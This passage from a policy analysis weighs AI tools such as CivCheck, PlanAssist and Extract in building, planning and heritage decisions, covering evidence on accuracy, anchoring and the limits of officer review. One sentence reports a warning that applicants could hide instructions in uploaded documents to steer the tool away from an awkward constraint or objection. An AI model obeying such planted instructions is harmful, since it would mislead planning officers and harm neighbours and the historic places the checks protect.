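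A rule-based checker could only reject the panel or refer it to a person, because no rule covers it. A language model could summarise the test and flag the small sample, but a person would still have to decide whether the evidence was good enough to allow the panel in a building where people sleep. The City of Seattle's *2021 Seattle Energy Code* also lets the official consider "other relevant circumstances", which nobody can list in advance, when comparing an alternative with the standard method.

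This argument is stronger than a claim that people are better at measuring stairs, because it concerns cases that the written rules do not settle. Part of it still depends on accuracy, since a good enough system might predict better than the official whether the panel is as strong as a standard wall. The rest concerns authority and would hold even if the system were more accurate. When the rules do not settle a case, somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough and how much doubt is tolerable, and the code gives that decision to an official who has to answer for it.

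The official may interpret the code and may also adopt policies that clarify how it applies, so a person does not have to interpret it anew for every plan. She could probably settle the meaning of a vague clause once, have a programmer write her reading into the software, and focus on unusual designs. The software would then apply her judgement to houses she had never considered, whether or not it suited them.

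### Disagreement among human reviewers

Supporters of automation can reply that human review is not very reliable either. The best evidence comes from AutoCodes, a project in which the industry group Fiatech and the International Code Council planned to compare software with ordinary plan review. The organisers sent the same 137 sheets of plans for a Target store to 13 American jurisdictions and asked them to check only access and exits, where the rules are fairly objective. The number of issues they raised varied widely, from one to 43, according to ENR's *Making the Case for Automated BIM Review*. The organisers scaled back the project because they had no stable human baseline for the software.

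The trial did not establish how many faults the plans contained, so it gives no miss rate for human reviewers. Some of the spread may reflect local rules or different commenting habits. But since one office raised 1 issue and another raised 43, probably either the first missed nearly all of the real issues or the second asked for dozens of needless changes.

Experts in Hong Kong also disagreed. Qiu and colleagues dropped 32 of their 100 open questions from the expert scoring because the raters' judgements of the answers differed too much. They add that even the government's Buildings Department may interpret the same provision in different ways.

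This reply weakens any argument for human review that assumes reviewers are accurate. It also makes Seattle's 92% harder to interpret, because the reviewers might not have agreed with each other much more often than that. It is a good reason to let software check routine items, such as exit widths, the same way everywhere. It is a weaker argument against the official's power over alternatives. Officials in two cities may disagree about the plastic panel because there is little evidence, and software that always gave the same answer could still be wrong.

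### Who decides in other cities

Other North American cities also use AI before or during review and leave the decision to staff. Honolulu uses CivCheck to screen applications for houses. In Sequeira's *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting*, the city's permitting director, Dawn Takeuchi Apuna, says that AI "doesn't necessarily catch or know how to make the decision on" the less clear-cut parts of a project, where a planner knows the context. Applications that went through the tool averaged 7.7 corrections, compared with 23.5 for those that did not. This comparison may overstate CivCheck's effect if better-organised applicants were more likely to use it.

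In Denver, the city's licensed professionals and subject experts still interpret the code and make final approvals, according to Mile High CRE's *City of Denver Selects CivCheck to Improve Permitting Efficiency*. The city accepts about 37% of applications in the first round and hopes CivCheck will raise this to 80%. Flor Alvidrez, the only council member to vote against the five-year contract of about $4.6 million, worried about the inaccuracy of AI systems in general. She also said local architects and developers had told her that AI might not be ready for complex zoning rules and site-specific conditions.

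Bellevue, near Seattle, is testing a different product, Govstream.ai. The City of Bellevue (2026) presents it as a way for staff to focus on "judgment rather than paperwork". Los Angeles has also launched an AI permitting tool. Sequeira reports that officials in cities with such tools generally want human reviewers to make the final decision. In Toronto, the chief building official decides on permits under Ontario's Building Code Act.

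The company that owns CivCheck takes the same view. Its co-chief executive, Cyrus Symoom, told Sequeira that the tool only checks facts and that planners are responsible for vetting the information if it makes a mistake. Planners therefore have to look for faults in plans that the tool has passed, even though the city bought the tool partly to save them that time.

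## PlanAssist and planning applications in England

PlanAssist is a tool that helps council planning officers in England with householder applications, which are requests to extend or alter a single home. While CivCheck checks facts such as the width of a hallway, PlanAssist also recommends whether to approve an application, which is often a matter of discretion. Google DeepMind is developing the tool, formerly called Augmented Planning Decisions, for the UK government with Google Cloud and the British AI company Faculty.

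The government launched a £10 million tender for the tool in November 2025, according to Planning Portal's *Planning news* (2025). Bidders had to build a working prototype, and planners helped assess the entries, according to the housing ministry (MHCLG) in *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026). The contract is worth £8.2 million, according to the UK government's *AI tool to slash planning decision times*. Councils in England receive about 350,000 planning applications a year. Nearly 70% are householder applications, and the government wants to cut the average time for these from eight weeks to four.

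### One extension from submission to decision

Suppose a couple in Barnet, north London, apply to build a two-storey extension at the side of their house. The software first checks the form, drawings and photographs for gaps. If the site plan is missing, the officer can ask for it on the first day rather than in the third week.

The software then looks for anything that restricts building on the site. It checks whether the house is listed and whether a tree preservation order protects a nearby tree, according to Blake (2026) in *PlanAssist Cuts UK Planning Time by 58% in Pilots*. It also searches earlier decisions on the property. It then identifies the national and local policies that apply and assesses the extension against each one. Larter and Thacker (2026) explain in *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning*, a Google DeepMind post, that it gives exact citations for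 the officer to verify.

One neighbour objects that a side window would face her bathroom, and another fears that the foundations will damage his oak tree. The software summarises their letters and drafts the officer's report, with reasons and proposed conditions. *How we're building AI to help fix the English planning system*, Faculty's account of the project (Maltby and Leow, 2026), lists three possible recommendations: accept, accept with conditions or decline. In this case, the draft might recommend accepting the application on condition that the side window has frosted glass.

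The officer can open each step to see what information the software used, and she can amend or overrule the result. On a visit to the street, she might notice that the extension would close the gap between two detached houses and make them look like a terrace. She could then refuse the application or ask for a narrower design. Officers rather than committees now decide house extensions, so councillors will not debate the draft before she decides.

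### The trials and the 58% figure

Barnet, Camden and Dorset councils began testing the tool in May 2026. The ministry chose them to cover different planning environments and computer systems. In June, Google's *Scaling the UK government’s AI vision* described the results so far as "early and experimental".

In October the government announced twelve more councils: Ashford, Bristol, Cumberland, Lambeth, Newcastle, North Lincolnshire, Nottingham, Redbridge, Rochdale, South Gloucestershire, Stoke-on-Trent and Westminster. They will join in three groups during a 12-month trial on live applications, according to *Will AI really speed up planning applications?* (2026), a guide by the architecture firm Urbanist Architecture. The government intends to offer PlanAssist to every council in England by the end of 2027, but councils will not have to use it.

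The main result from the first three councils is a 58% cut in the time officers spend on assessment tasks. Urbanist Architecture reports that Google describes this as a reduction in average officer time. But *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026) gives the figure as "up to 58%", which would normally mean the best result rather than the average. It is also unclear how much of the time spent checking and correcting the drafts is counted in the figure.

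The figure does not measure how long the couple in Barnet wait. Faster assessments could shorten their wait considerably if the application spends most of the eight weeks in a queue for a free officer, but would help much less if it is waiting for neighbours' comments or revised drawings. The queue explanation has some support from research by the engineering firm AtkinsRéalis, in which 69% of respondents named councils' lack of resources as the main cause of delay (Eichler, 2026, *Resource shortages blamed for planning delays*).

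How much time PlanAssist saves a planning department depends on how much of its officers' time goes on householder applications, such as house extensions. MHCLG puts householder and similar applications at about 70% of an officer's workload, whereas the government's press release puts householder applications at nearly 70% of the total number. These are different quantities, because an extension takes less work than a housing estate. If householder cases took 70% of officers' time and PlanAssist cut that time by 58%, a council would free about 41% of its officers' time. The saving would fall to about 23% if householder cases took 40% of their time.

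The 58% figure also does not cover errors. An officer could save an hour because the software found the right policies or because she stopped reading the drawings. To tell these apart, the councils would need to report how often the drafts missed something important and how often officers changed the recommendation. The number of decisions overturned on appeal would also help, although it may be too early to count them.

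### Officer review and near-instant processing

The government promised in a press release that a qualified planning officer will review and approve every assessment before any decision. MHCLG says in a post that weighing competing considerations remains the officer's job, "and that will not change". The post also gives the long-term goal as "near instant processing for routine decisions".

The promise and the goal are compatible if "processing" means preparing the file. The software could have a draft ready minutes after the last comment arrives, and an officer could then spend half an hour or a morning on it. The couple would get a decision much sooner than they do now, but not instantly.

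If the goal is a decision within minutes of the application, an officer cannot visit the street or consider neighbours' letters, which will not yet have been written. The post also promises, more loosely, that an officer will "always be involved in the decision-making process". An officer who approves forty drafts in a morning with little scrutiny would arguably meet that wording.

The government could reach near-instant decisions more openly by changing the rules. Homeowners in England can already build some smaller extensions without applying for planning permission, under permitted development rights. If Parliament or ministers widened those rights, software could check that a design met the published limits, as SolarAPP+ does for solar panels. Elected politicians would then have decided that a neighbour's loss of light need not be considered case by case for extensions below a certain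 size. A tool that recommends approval to an officer who has no time to disagree could have the same effect without anyone having made that decision.

A proper review need not take many officers. Reviewing about 240,000 householder applications a year at half an hour each would take 120,000 hours. If an officer works 1,600 hours a year, that is 75 officers for the whole of England, or about one for every four councils. Reviews of two hours each, which would allow for some site visits, would take about 300 officers, or roughly one per council. The greater danger to the review is probably a target under which the officer's half hour counts as a delay.

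### What a real review would involve

The officer assessing the Barnet extension should look at the drawings and photographs before she reads the recommendation, as Seattle's reviewers did in the CivCheck compliance test. She would then be more likely to notice the gap between the houses.

She would also need to look for things the draft leaves out. Urbanist Architecture advises officers to check for omissions as closely as they check conclusions, by comparing the assessment with the source records, the current drawings and the site's known constraints. There are only two letters from neighbours, so she could read both in full. If she agrees with the draft, she could still write the reasons on the main point of dispute herself, which would help ensure that she thinks it through.

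Councils would have to make it practical for officers to disagree with a draft. If accepting a draft takes one click and rejecting it means writing a new report the same day, officers will probably accept some drafts they have doubts about. Councils could track how often officers change the recommendation, but a low rate might mean either that the drafts are good or that officers are not reading them. A training exercise that included a few drafts with deliberate mistakes would show more clearly whether officers are checking them.

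All this would use up some of the 58% saving. How much depends on where the saving came from, since an officer who no longer has to search through policy documents can check the draft carefully and still finish sooner than before.

### Delay, consistency and officers' time

The main argument for PlanAssist is that slow decisions do harm. Chris Williamson, president of the Royal Institute of British Architects, told the ministry that planning backlogs had significantly delayed projects at 80% of architects' practices, and that more than 10% had abandoned projects. These figures cover more than house extensions, and councils are not the only cause of delay. MHCLG's *Data-driven development management* (2026) says that applicants' details can be incomplete or hard to understand, so officers have to follow them up. PlanAssist's document check could help with that, but not with delays caused by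 unresponsive consultees or badly designed extensions.

PlanAssist could also make assessments more consistent. Two officers in the same council may overlook different policies, and software that searches the same documents every time should reduce these differences. However, it could also repeat its mistakes. If it misreads Barnet's policy on side extensions, the error could affect every side extension in the borough, and the council would have to revisit them all.

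It is better to aim for consistency in finding the relevant policies and facts than for identical outcomes, because sites differ. The officer can still reach different decisions on different sites.

The third argument is that the tool would save officers time. *Planning staff shortages threaten 1.5 million homes target, warns union* (Eichler, 2026) reports research by the trade union UNISON which found that one in ten council planning posts in England is vacant. If officers spent less time on loft conversions, they could spend more on new housing. This benefit depends on councils keeping the posts and moving the saved hours to harder cases, which the tool cannot ensure. Officers may also have more to read in future, as Maltby and Leow say that objections written with AI tools are already arriving in higher volumes.

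### Anchoring on the draft

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. An officer who starts from "approve with frosted glass" may spend her time on the window and never ask whether the extension should be there. GadgetBond's *UK rolls out Google DeepMind's PlanAssist AI for housing decisions* (2026) includes an image of an application form with a green stamp reading "PlanAssist Recommended Approval - for planner review". The image may be promotional and may not match the officer's screen, but a stamp like that would make the recommendation the first thing she sees.

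The developers reply that the officer reviews every line and can overrule the tool. Senior officers who sign a junior colleague's report face the same problem, but they can ask the colleague about the site.

An AI tool can give a council much of the same help without recommending a decision. Leeds has piloted a tool that drafts sections of the officer's report but, according to Leeds City Council's *Xylo Core*, does not evaluate planning merits or recommend approval or refusal. The officer must approve each paragraph. The draft's wording could still influence her, but she has to reach the conclusion herself. PlanAssist could achieve something similar by hiding its recommendation until the officer has recorded a provisional view.

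### Constraints that the draft does not mention

Suppose the neighbour's oak has been protected since 1974, but the order exists only on a paper map in the council's archive. The software finds no order, so the draft does not mention the tree. The draft's citations are all correct, so checking them would not reveal the mistake. The officer's best clue is the neighbour's letter, but she will see his remark about the oak only if the summary keeps it or she reads the original.

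Planning officers miss constraints too. According to the government's press release, many local rules are "hidden away in hundreds of pages of documents", and software will probably search those pages more thoroughly than a tired person, but only if it can read them. Councils are still digitising their records, some with Extract, another government AI tool. The government has committed to requiring councils to publish key planning documents as open data by the end of 2027, and wants PlanAssist to be available everywhere by then. Some councils may therefore start using the tool before their records are complete. Until the records are complete, a draft that states "no digital record found" would be safer than one that leaves the subject out.

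Other errors can come from the application itself. If the couple remove the side window in a revised drawing and the software uses the old one, the draft will include a window that is no longer in the plans. Applicants also have a motive to hide instructions in uploaded documents, which Urbanist Architecture warns could steer the tool away from an awkward constraint or objection.

### Reasons for the applicant

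If the council refuses the extension, the couple need to know why, so that they can change the design or appeal. A fluent paragraph about "harm to the character of the area" may not tell them whether the problem is the width, the roof or the lost gap. Officers write vague paragraphs too, but PlanAssist has the advantage of recording every step of its work. If the council let the couple's architect see that record, she could use it to find an out-of-date drawing.

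However, the record shows only how the software produced the draft, not why the officer agreed with it. If she accepted the draft without considering the street, the council has no further reasons to give when the couple ask why the gap mattered more than their need for a bedroom.

Better records and models would reduce the number of missing constraints, but the council would still have to answer for how it weighed the couple's interests against their neighbours'.

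### The Planning Inspectorate's guidance on AI

If a council refuses an application, the applicant can appeal to the Planning Inspectorate, the national body whose inspectors decide planning appeals. The Inspectorate published its guidance *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence* in September 2024 and updated it in February 2026, according to an article by RICS, the surveyors' professional body. The guidance applies to material that applicants, councils, expert witnesses, neighbours and others send to the Inspectorate in England and Wales. It does not set rules for how a council uses PlanAssist when it first decides an application.

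Anyone who has deliberately used AI to draft or substantially rewrite text, summarise documents or create images must declare it. In the declaration, they must describe how they used the AI and what checks they made, and accept responsibility for accuracy. Spellcheckers and similar routine tools are exempt. Improper use of AI may count as unreasonable behaviour, for which an inspector can order one side to pay the other's costs.

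Under the guidance, councils that use AI to summarise documents must send the originals, because a summary alone might break the appeal regulations and could leave out something the inspector needs to consider. If Barnet refused the extension and the couple appealed, the council would have to declare its use of PlanAssist and supply both neighbours' letters. The inspector would see the remark about the oak even if the officer had read only a summary.

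This protection works mainly for refusals. Applicants rarely appeal against a permission they wanted, and neighbours in England have no right to appeal to the Inspectorate when a council approves a scheme. Overlooking a tree preservation order is more likely to cause a wrong approval than a wrong refusal, so an inspector would probably never see the case. A low rate of decisions overturned on appeal would therefore be weak evidence that PlanAssist's recommendations to approve were sound.

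### The lack of a published evaluation

As of early December 2026, PlanAssist appears to have no full public evaluation and no algorithmic transparency record, the government's standard form for describing how such a tool works and affects decisions. These records became mandatory for central government departments in 2025, according to the OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages other public bodies, such as councils, to complete them. A central department pays for PlanAssist but councils use it, so it does not fit clearly into either group.

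Leeds City Council published a record for Xylo Core in November 2025, before the tool was in full use. In the planned pilot, about ten officers would each handle one or two applications a week. The record names the language models, lists the main risks and reports initial accuracy of at least 85% on document checks and policy suggestions, against a target of at least 99%. It does not explain how the testers defined a correct answer, so the 85% is hard to interpret, but councillors and residents can still see that the tool was making a noticeable number of mistakes at that stage.

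The London Assembly, which scrutinises the city's mayor, announced in November that its planning committee would continue an investigation into AI in planning (*AI planning tools rolled out across London boroughs*, 2026).

The 12-month trial could supply much of the missing evidence. For a sample of applications, a second officer could assess each case without seeing PlanAssist's draft, and a senior planner could examine every case where the two officers disagreed. The councils could then report how often the draft or the officers had missed something, along with the hours saved and the total wait for a decision.

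## Listed buildings and conservation areas in England

PlanAssist can identify a house as listed, but an officer then has to work out what makes the building important, how much damage the proposal would do and whether anything justifies that damage. Changes that affect a listed building's special character, even indoors, need *listed building consent* and may also need planning permission. The officer faces similar questions in a conservation area, a district that the council protects for its special architectural or historic interest, such as a Georgian square or an old village centre.

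### The duties in the 1990 Act

Under section 16 of the *Planning (Listed Buildings and Conservation Areas) Act 1990*, the local planning authority or the Secretary of State grants or refuses listed building consent. Whoever decides must have "special regard to the desirability of preserving the building or its setting" and any features of special architectural or historic interest. Section 66 applies the same duty to decisions about planning permission, for example when a developer wants to build flats beside a listed church. Section 72 requires special attention to preserving or enhancing the character or appearance of a conservation area, as LexisNexis' *Heritage policy* explains.

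The government has decided to extend the "special regard" duty to World Heritage Sites, scheduled monuments, protected wrecks and registered battlefields, parks and gardens, according to MHCLG's *Government response to the proposed reforms to the National Planning Policy Framework* (2026).

### Barnwell Manor and the weight of preservation

The Act does not specify how much weight to give preservation. The Court of Appeal considered this question in *Barnwell Manor Wind Energy Ltd v East Northamptonshire District Council and Others* (2014). A planning inspector had allowed four wind turbines near Lyveden New Bield, an unfinished Elizabethan lodge in Northamptonshire, and the High Court had quashed the permission. The Court of Appeal dismissed the wind company's appeal. Lord Justice Sullivan held that a decision-maker balancing harm against benefits must give "considerable importance and weight"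 to the desirability of preserving a listed building or its setting, and that careful consideration alone is not enough.

The case also concerned how to judge the harm. One argument for the turbines was that a reasonable observer would see them as a modern addition, separate from the historic landscape. Estates Gazette reports that this test was not enough on its own to determine the extent of the harm, and that a setting can contribute to a building's significance even if nobody has access to it.

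After Barnwell Manor, a planning report that discusses harm at length can still lead to an unlawful decision if its author treats the harm as an ordinary factor. A language model could put the words "considerable importance and weight" into every report it drafted, as councils can already do with a standard paragraph. The phrase does not show that the harm made any difference to the outcome.

### How the 2026 policy weighs harm against benefit

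The government published a new National Planning Policy Framework, its planning policy for England, on 17 August 2026. Under the previous version, officers sorted harm to protected buildings into "substantial" and "less than substantial". Turley's *What the NPPF 2026 means for heritage decision making* (2026) reports that the new version drops the second label and distinguishes total loss, substantial harm and other harm. Applicants have to assess what is significant about the building and identify the likely effect on it.

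The revised NPPF also defines substantial harm for the first time, as harm that would "seriously affect a key element of the asset's significance" (Dehon, Townsend and colleagues, 2026, *The revised NPPF*). The definition makes the question clearer, but somebody still has to decide which elements are key and what counts as serious.

Substantial harm is much harder to justify than lesser harm. Under the *Draft National Planning Policy Framework* (2025), which Turley describes as close to the published version, a council would refuse a proposal that would cause substantial harm unless it was necessary for substantial public benefits that outweighed the harm, or the building had no other realistic future. The council would weigh lesser harm against any public benefits.

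Decision-makers must now give "substantial weight", rather than the previous "great weight", to conserving a protected building. MHCLG rejected some people's fears that this would weaken protection, and added a paragraph confirming that any harm is a matter of considerable importance and weight, which brings the Barnwell Manor wording into policy. Even in what the government calls a more rules-based planning system, the decision-maker ultimately decides how much weight to give, within the limits of public law. The policy sets out a sequence of questions for officers and stresses the seriousness of harm, but it contains no formula that software could calculate.

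### New windows for one house in a listed terrace

Suppose a terrace of eight houses from 1825 is listed and stands in a conservation area. The owner of number 5 wants to replace her six draughty front windows with double-glazed timber copies. She needs listed building consent, so section 16 applies. Section 72 also applies because the terrace is in a conservation area.

Software could collect most of the file in minutes, including the entry on the national list, confirmation that the house is inside the conservation area, and the earlier decisions. Those decisions include consent for double-glazed copies at number 2 in 1998 and number 7 in 2011. The council has no record of consent for the plastic windows at number 3.

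The list entry mentions "sash windows" but not their age. Many entries contain little detail, because their legal purpose is to identify a building. In the Planning Inspectorate's *Appeal Decisions* on replacement windows in a block of listed flats in Camden, the inspector called the entry "unusually detailed" for that reason. Entries also go out of date. An article in Context (2026), the magazine of the Institute of Historic Building Conservation, notes that the entry for King's Cross Station in London does not mention its 2012 redevelopment.

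The officer therefore visits number 5. She finds that four of the windows have thin glazing bars and rippled old glass, while the two on the ground floor date from the 1970s. Software might have worked this out from good photographs, since the age of a window is a matter of fact, even if establishing it takes expertise.

She then has to decide why the four old windows matter. *Understanding heritage significance in planning decisions in England* (Somers, 2025) lists the four main kinds of value recognised by Historic England, the government's heritage adviser: historic, evidential, aesthetic and communal. If the windows matter mainly for the regular pattern they give the terrace (aesthetic value), good copies would preserve most of their significance. If they matter as surviving examples of how joiners and glassmakers worked in 1825 (evidential value), replacing them with even perfect copies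 would destroy that significance. Both views are reasonable, and the degree of harm depends on which one the officer takes.

The earlier consents do not settle the matter either. A system that learned from past decisions might recommend approval because both previous applicants succeeded. The officer could conclude the opposite, since each replacement leaves fewer original windows in the terrace and makes the remaining ones more important. There is also no safe rule about materials. Before *Guinness & Anor v Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government* reached the High Court in 2014, a council and then an inspector had refused to let the owners of a listed building in Hampshire replace steel windows with timber ones.

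The officer concludes that losing the four windows would cause harm, but not substantial harm. Replacing them would make the house warmer and reduce its fuel use. Millhouse (2026), in *Heritage, public benefit and the new NPPF*, welcomes the policy's clearer recognition of public benefits, which can include energy efficiency. But the policy requires proposals to avoid or minimise harm, and a second pane fitted inside each old window would save much of the heat without removing anything. The officer suggests double glazing for the two 1970s windows and internal panes for the other four. The owner amends her application and gets consent.

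| Question | Could software settle it? |
|---|---|
| Is the house listed? | Yes, from the national list |
| Is it in the conservation area? | Yes, if the boundary map is right |
| What did the council allow next door? | Yes, if the records are complete |
| How old are the windows? | Perhaps, with good photographs |
| Why do they matter, and how much? | It could suggest an answer, but this needs judgement |
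| How serious is the harm? | It could apply the definition, but "key" and "seriously" need judgement |
| Do the benefits justify the harm? | It could list them, but somebody has to weigh them |

### Extract and the reliability of the basic facts

The answers to the factual questions in the table depend on records that many councils still keep as scanned paper. Extract, an AI tool from the housing ministry and the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, turns conservation area documents, tree preservation orders and Article 4 directions into digital records. An Article 4 direction withdraws permitted development rights, so the owner of an unlisted house may need permission for changes that would otherwise be allowed automatically, such as new windows. Every council in England has had free access to Extract since June 2026, according to MHCLG Digital's *Extract is here* (2026).

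An officer uploads a scan, and large language models pull out details such as dates. In a separate step, Extract finds the map in the document and uses place names and the shapes of roads and buildings to line it up with a modern map, then traces the boundary and converts it into coordinates. This takes two minutes on average, compared with 15 minutes to two hours by hand. The officer checks each part against the original and corrects any errors before exporting the record.

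The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence's *Extract evaluation* compared the tool's output with existing digital records for 413 documents. The ranges below are estimates of how the tool would perform on all such documents in England.

| Document | Number tested | Maps needing only minor edits | Good map in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation areas | 211 | 81–89% | 79% |
| Article 4 directions | 80 | 40–58% | 39% |
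| Tree preservation orders | 122 | 58–72% | 56% |
| All | 413 | 59–72% | 64% |

About a third of the drafts would therefore need more than minor corrections. For 14% of documents, the tool produced a good map on some runs and a poor one on others, so an officer who uploads the same scan twice may get different boundaries. The *Extract evaluation* concludes that the tool "is not suitable to be an automated solution".

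Even a "good" map can be wrong about a particular house. For conservation areas, the test requires the overlap between the tool's boundary and the council's to cover at least 80% of the land inside either boundary. If a conservation area had 100 equal plots, a map that left out 20 of them would still count as good (80/100), and so would one that wrongly added 25 (100/125). A map could leave out the whole terrace of eight houses and still pass. Officers are supposed to catch such errors when they review the draft, but because the test allows them, the two-thirds success rate is a poor guide to whether software could safely rely on unchecked drafts.

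Extract did best on maps of conservation areas, partly because most came from recent appraisals. Old maps are harder to match with today's streets. Crowded maps are harder to trace, and Extract failed on one of the Regent's Canal in London that showed two conservation areas and several other categories of building and land. Its success rate was lowest for Article 4 directions. If a direction is missing from the digital map, the owner of an unlisted house may think she can replace her old sash windows without planning permission.

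People make mistakes with these records too. Extract correctly recorded the date a council made a tree preservation order in 93% of cases, compared with 66% for the manual records, where most of the errors were dates that officers had left blank. However, the comparison used documents that councils had already digitised, which may be easier than the remaining ones. For facts like this, the case for human review depends on the error rate and should weaken as the tool improves.

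### The argument from place and community

One argument for human judgement draws on two international texts about heritage. Australian members of ICOMOS, the International Council on Monuments and Sites, published the Burra Charter in 1979. Somers describes it as a challenge to a European approach that focused on buildings and monuments. The Charter concerns places, and recognises their social value as well as their scientific, aesthetic and historic value. The Nara Document on Authenticity, which experts wrote at a meeting in Japan in 1994, states that fixed criteria cannot be used to judge heritage value or authenticity, because these judgements differ between cultures and even within one. Neither text is part of English law, but Historic England's idea of communal value is similar to the Charter's idea of social value.

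The argument has four steps:

1. A place's heritage value depends partly on what it means to the people connected with it.
2. This meaning varies between places and changes over time, so nobody can write complete criteria for it in advance.
3. A decision-maker therefore has to find out what the particular place means to those people.
4. Only a person can do this well enough to decide.

The first step is plainly right about a village church or a pub where a community has met for generations. It matters less for the windows of number 5, which most residents have probably never thought about. The step also has a weaker basis in statute than in guidance. *Balancing Harm and Benefit* (Bolgar, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 1990 Act protects "special architectural or historic interest", while planning policy uses the broader idea of significance.

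The second step is well supported. One of the cases in Designing Buildings' *Planning appeal summaries 2025* concerned bathrooms on the top floor of a house built for the dramatist W. S. Gilbert. The inspector decided that they would not disturb the simple layout of small rooms or the building's social hierarchy. A general checklist would be unlikely to have an entry for that. People also disagree about whole styles. Somers gives the example of Brutalist buildings, which some find beautiful and others ugly.

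The last step is the weakest, because a large language model doesn't need a fixed checklist. It could read 200 letters from residents, several local histories and a century of parish newsletters, while the officer might have moved to the district last month. She may still understand the place better after a morning of conversations there, but that depends on what models can do now and could change.

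A different fourth step could rest on accountability rather than ability. Residents may reasonably want a person they can question and hold responsible to weigh their attachment to a place against somebody else's plans. But this supports a role for residents and elected councillors at least as much as for a heritage officer. Bolgar and colleagues propose workshops in which residents and specialists discuss a site before anyone has fixed a design. A council that took the Burra Charter seriously would probably worry more about the lack of such discussions than about which software drafts the report.

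### The argument from irreversible loss

Builders can replace a badly wired solar panel, but they cannot restore a window from 1825 after somebody has smashed it up in a skip. This gives a second argument:

1. Nobody can recover historic fabric once it is lost. A copy may look the same but does not carry the same evidence of the past.
2. A mistaken approval is therefore permanent, while an owner whose application fails can usually appeal or try again.
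3. A decision that might be permanently wrong needs an effective check before it takes effect.
4. A person who considers the case first is the best available check.

The argument's first step, that a building's fabric is irreplaceable, is almost true by definition, but some fabric matters very little. The 1970s windows at number 5, for example, are literally irreplaceable, but nobody minds losing them.

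Refusals can also cause permanent loss, which complicates the second step. Bolgar and colleagues warn that buildings may stay empty or underused when projects stall, which increases the risk of decay. If an officer refuses the only affordable plan for a derelict mill, the roof may fall in before anyone proposes another plan. For ordinary alterations to an occupied house, though, a mistaken approval is usually worse than a mistaken refusal.

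Suppose a council thinks that wrongly approving the loss of a historic feature is ten times as bad as wrongly refusing permission. If *p* is the chance that approval would be a mistake, the council should approve only if 10*p* is less than 1 − *p*, which means *p* must be below 1/11, or about 9%. If the two errors were equally bad, the limit would be 50%. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to demand more certainty before approving. A machine could apply the 9% limit as easily as a person could, but somebody has to choose the ten-to-one ratio, because data about windows cannot determine it.

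The fourth step depends on accuracy. If software were better than officers at recognising rare fabric, the risk of irreversible loss would be a reason to use it, probably together with a person, since each may catch mistakes the other misses. The argument strongly supports a careful check before work starts, but gives weaker support for requiring a human to do it.

It also affects which decisions a council could automate first. Norway's immigration directorate automates only approvals, which protects applicants from a wrongful automatic refusal. In heritage cases, an automatic approval could allow the building to be destroyed. Automatically refusing an application to replace windows would be safer for the windows but unfair to an owner who had a good reason for replacing them. A council could sensibly automate only consents for work that does no harm, if it could define that work tightly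 enough, and leave all other decisions to people.

### Inconsistent experts and models of their criteria

A supporter of automation could reply that both arguments compare software with an ideal officer. Somers examined 25 heritage statements, the documents in which applicants explain what is significant about a building, taking five from each of five English councils. Somers found an overall lack of quality or understanding, and adds that people often apply heritage values subjectively. The official terms also differ, since national policy refers to archaeological, architectural, artistic and historic interest, while Historic England uses its own four values. In 2017 Historic England drafted a version that would have matched the policy, but never adopted it.

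Somers studied applicants' statements, so this evidence shows that officers often start from poor information, but not how often two officers would decide the same case differently. Measuring that would require giving the same applications to several officers working separately.

The reply is stronger if developers can model what good experts do. If ten experienced conservation officers each assessed 500 window applications and a developer trained a system on their answers, its recommendations might well be more consistent than any one officer's, and perhaps better than those of an overworked planner with no heritage training. Windows are a promising subject because councils see so many similar cases. The system could also flag an officer's decision as unusual and prompt her to explain it.

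The results would be less reliable where the criteria change. Decisions from before August 2026 use the old category of "less than substantial harm", and Turley expects the government will have to update its guidance before people can interpret the new levels correctly. Taste changes more slowly but can matter more. In the early 1960s the authorities allowed the demolition of the Euston Arch, a monumental gateway to a London railway station, which many people now regard as a serious mistake. A model trained on the expert opinion of one period would keep applying that opinion until somebody decided to retrain the model.

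Modelling the experts also does little to answer the argument from place and community, because their criteria may leave out what residents value, though that objection applies equally to the human experts. The argument from irreversible loss is weaker. If the model made fewer mistaken approvals than officers did, requiring an officer's unaided judgement would lead to the loss of more historic fabric than it saved.

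The Extract results do not show which of these positions is right, because the evaluation scored maps, dates and text. It did not test whether the tool could explain why a conservation area matters or judge whether a proposal would harm it. A useful test would include buildings whose importance is not obvious from the list entry and compare the system's answers with the range of answers from several officers.

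### What heritage bodies say about AI

The National Lottery Heritage Fund, the largest funder of UK heritage, promises "effective and proportionate human oversight" in *How we'll use artificial intelligence* (2025). It also promises to use AI tools only where it is confident in their accuracy, and to be open about where it has knowingly used them. The policy does not require a person to make each grant decision, and the Fund describes it as a basis for more detailed policies. It governs the Fund's own work and does not affect who grants listed building consent.

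Historic England's *Planning Bulletin* (2025) drew attention to the government's proposals for "AI-augmented decision-making". Neither the Burra Charter nor the Nara Document mentions AI, so any rule about AI based on them is an interpretation.

Rachel Fisher, chief executive of the Royal Town Planning Institute, welcomed the Extract tool at its launch but said that a planner's work "should never be fully autonomous". MHCLG Digital's *Extract* (2026) likewise describes the tool as supporting officers, who confirm that its records are accurate before anyone uses them.

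The closest thing to a rule about irreversible loss is the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which the member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, adopted in 2021. It calls for a person to make the final decision where the effects are irreversible or difficult to reverse. The recommendation is not binding and covers AI in general, but it fits heritage well. Under it, a person would decide about the four old windows at number 5, while the two from the 1970s would be a much easier case for software.

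## Historic-site reviews in the United States and their AI data platform

Section 106 of the National Historic Preservation Act of 1966 requires federal agencies to look for historic places that a project could affect, and to consider those effects, before funding or permitting the project. When a power company plans a line across open country in the American West, many of the historic places in its path may not be on any list. The Advisory Council on Historic Preservation (ACHP), the independent federal agency that oversees these reviews, is building an AI platform to speed up the search.

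Section 106 requires an agency to find out what is at a site, consult the right people and consider what they say. The agency does not have to choose the least harmful option, as DeSantis (2023) explains for the US Congress in *Historic Properties and Federal Responsibilities*. Because Section 106 protects a site only through this procedure, it matters a good deal which steps software takes over.

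### One transmission line in four steps

Suppose a company wants to build a 50-mile transmission line from a wind farm to a city, and part of the route crosses federal land.

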